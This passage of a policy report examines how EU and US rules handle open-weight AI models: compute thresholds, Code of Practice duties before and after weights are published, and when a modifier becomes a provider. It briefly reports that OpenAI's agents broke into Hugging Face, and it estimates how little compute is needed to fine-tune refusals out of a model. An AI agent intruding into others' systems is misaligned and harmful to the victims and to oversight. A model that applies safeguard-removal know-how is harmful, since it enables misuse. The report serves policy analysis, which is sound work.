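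2.1 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This estimate puts gpt-oss-120b below the threshold. The total could be higher if the published hours omit work that counts towards it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training starts. The developer can argue that the model is weaker than its computing total suggests, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rule out the argument that existing or planned safeguards exempt a model from the class. This rule suits open-weight models because attackers can remove many of their safeguards.

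The guidelines suit open weights less well in another respect, because they define the most capable class by comparison with the best models of the day, so the standard rises over time. In 2028, a developer could argue that a new model with the same abilities as GLM-5.3 no longer belongs in the class. The fixed compute threshold limits this effect, because the developer would have to prove that any model above 10²⁵ FLOP falls outside the class.

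### What the Code of Practice requires before release

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets them out in a chapter on safety and security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called this chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

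Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, and xAI has signed the safety chapter. The list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* does not include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai, which make many of the strongest open-weight models. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

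Signatories must set measurable risk levels and may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must leave a safety margin in case the model's abilities improve after testing or other people disable its safeguards. They must also give an unredacted copy of their criteria to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models. OpenAI did not show METR its thresholds for gpt-oss, but under the Code it would have to explain them to the AI Office.

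Testers must try at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it would. The Code mentions fine-tuning as one method, and OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss is an example. Safeguards must also be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including fine-tuning attacks, given how the developer plans to distribute the model.

This is a demanding standard for an open release. Given TamperBench's results, a developer that takes the Code seriously would have to show that the risk is acceptable without relying on refusals. But the Code does not define "sufficiently robust", and each company sets its own risk levels.

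The Code also suggests staged access, in which a developer holds back the weights at first, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. It sets no minimum delay but describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Z.ai published the weights after about ten business days, so an outside tester who first got the model on launch day would have had about half that time before the release became irreversible.

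### Which duties survive publication

| Duty under the Code | Before the weights are public | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | The developer can test it and cancel the release | The developer can keep testing, but bad results cannot undo the release |
| Maintain safeguards | The developer can change the weights or add server checks | The developer can publish a safer version, but existing copies stay the same |
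| Give outside evaluators access | The developer has to arrange it | Mostly done, because evaluators can download the model |
| Monitor use | The developer can read logs from its own service | The developer can see its own service and public traces of other use |
| Report serious incidents | The developer may find them in its logs | The developer can report only those it learns about |
| Protect the weights from theft | Required for the most capable models | The duty ends |
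| Withdraw or recall the model | The developer can shut down its service | The developer can remove its own download page but not other people's copies |

Developers can still monitor a model after publishing it. Samwald and colleagues list methods that work without server logs, such as searching public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of the model. A developer can also pay for reports of flaws and ask companies that use the model what has gone wrong. These methods could well have found the altered versions of GLM-5.3 that people advertised openly, but they would probably miss a criminal group that keeps its copy private.

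Incident reporting has the same weakness. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. These periods begin when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved, which may never happen if an attacker uses a private copy.

Even a developer with full logs may not satisfy regulators. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the EU lawmaker Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

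The Code's security duty reflects marginal risk. Signatories don't have to protect a model's weights if a more capable model can already be downloaded, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one. As open-weight models improve, this exemption covers more closed models. The exemption could be a mistake for a model that is weaker overall but unusually good at biology, and the Code has no method for comparing such a model with a downloadable one that is stronger overall.

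The Commission can order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. Once people have downloaded the model, an order could reduce the number of new users but not retrieve existing copies, so the threat of a fine before publication may do more good than an order afterwards.

That threat depends on enforcement. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October, critics were complaining about the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

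### When someone who changes a model becomes its provider

Most people who fine-tune a model do not take on a provider's duties. The Commission's usual test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original:

C_modification > C_original / 3

Suppose a company trains a model with 300 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token, which gives 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anyone who uses more than one third of that, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to modify the model becomes a provider. A modifier who trains all the weights would pass this threshold after 5 trillion tokens.

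| Change to the model | Tokens | Compute | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals with 1,000 short examples | 500,000 | 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 0.00001% |
| Harmful biology training, as long as in *Deep Ignorance* | 305 million | 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.006% |
| Specialising the model in medicine | 100 billion | 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 2% |
| Retraining it on a huge new collection of text | 6 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 120% |

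Only the last of these changes meets the test. If the original model's total compute is unknown, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The first three changes would fall below that threshold too.

The test works well for the hospital that fine-tunes a model on discharge letters, since it could not reasonably take on the duties of a major AI developer, but not for the removal of safeguards, where a tiny amount of computing can greatly increase risk. Even the million-dollar attacker that OpenAI imagined might stay below the limit for gpt-oss, which is a third of the model's training time, or 700,000 H100 hours. That would cost $1.4 million at an assumed $2 an hour.

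A regulator could still argue that removing the refusals from a model like GLM-5.3 significantly raises its systemic risk, however little computing the removal takes. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes the underlying test as whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) adds that the Commission judges this case by case.

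The European Commission's FAQ supports the opposite reading, because it describes modifiers as becoming providers specifically when they pass the one-third limit. The guidelines do not bind the EU's highest court, which could settle the question. For now, the law mostly deals with cheap tampering by requiring the original developer to anticipate it. Someone who uses an altered model to break into a hospital's computer systems still commits a crime, whether or not they count as a provider.

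### The American approach

The United States has no comparable federal law. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models instead of restricting those then available. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in future, and recommended building the ability to detect and respond to new dangers.

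That was reasonable advice for models much weaker than GLM-5.3, but it works only if the government notices a dangerous change before the weights are released.

US states have since passed their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU threshold, and does not exempt open-weight models. Developers must publish information about a model's risks when they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state. The largest developers must also publish their safety frameworks. The law does not require state approval before a release. New York has passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027.

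The US federal dispute in 2026 has been mostly about competition with China. In July, White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of large-scale distillation of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could impose sanctions or add Chinese companies to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to them. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites a report that leading AI companies or their allies lobby the administration every three to five months to ban open-weight models.

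Uren opposes a ban on foreign open-weight models, partly because they are cheaper and partly for the reasons that led Hugging Face to use one. Sanctions would also be a poor safety measure. They could make it harder for Moonshot AI to get chips for its next model, but they would not affect existing copies of Kimi K3. If the complaint is distillation, sanctions would do little about equally dangerous models that developers trained honestly.

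### The case for release thresholds

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose shared standards that would set stricter release conditions for stronger models. Developers might eventually give the weights of some models only to verified users for approved purposes. Özcan and colleagues also want more research on safeguards and better outside defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

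The main argument for a shared risk limit is that developers currently decide for themselves how much risk to accept. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. A shared limit would also curb the gradual rise in accepted risk that comes from judging each release by its marginal risk. The EU's Code requires measurable risk levels but lets each signatory set its own.

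The benchmark behind such a limit might miss a dangerous ability that appears only after months of expert fine-tuning. The limit might also block a model whose knowledge of viruses mainly helps vaccine researchers. Regulators would have to revise the limit as defences improve.

The most serious objection to limiting open releases is that developers abroad might ignore the limit. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable models from malicious users elsewhere. Seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. An American limit would therefore not cover many of the strongest downloadable models, and it would leave users who want an American alternative with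 fewer choices.

EU law partly answers this objection because it covers foreign companies that offer models in Europe, even for free. Z.ai and Moonshot AI also sell hosted services, so they could lose European customers if they broke the law. That threat is weaker against a developer with no European business, and Europeans could still download its model from a site outside Europe.

China may have its own reasons to agree to limits. Uren cites reports that Beijing is considering export controls on new AI models, including open-weight ones. Uren also doubts that the government will stay comfortable with companies publishing powerful hacking tools whose safeguards anyone can remove. If China restricted these releases, a shared threshold would cover far more of the supply, though the two governments would still have to trust each other's tests.

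Finland and Norway, supported by 20 other countries and the EU, have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety. Uuk reports that the body could help develop common tests, but that the US government opposes international AI regulation.
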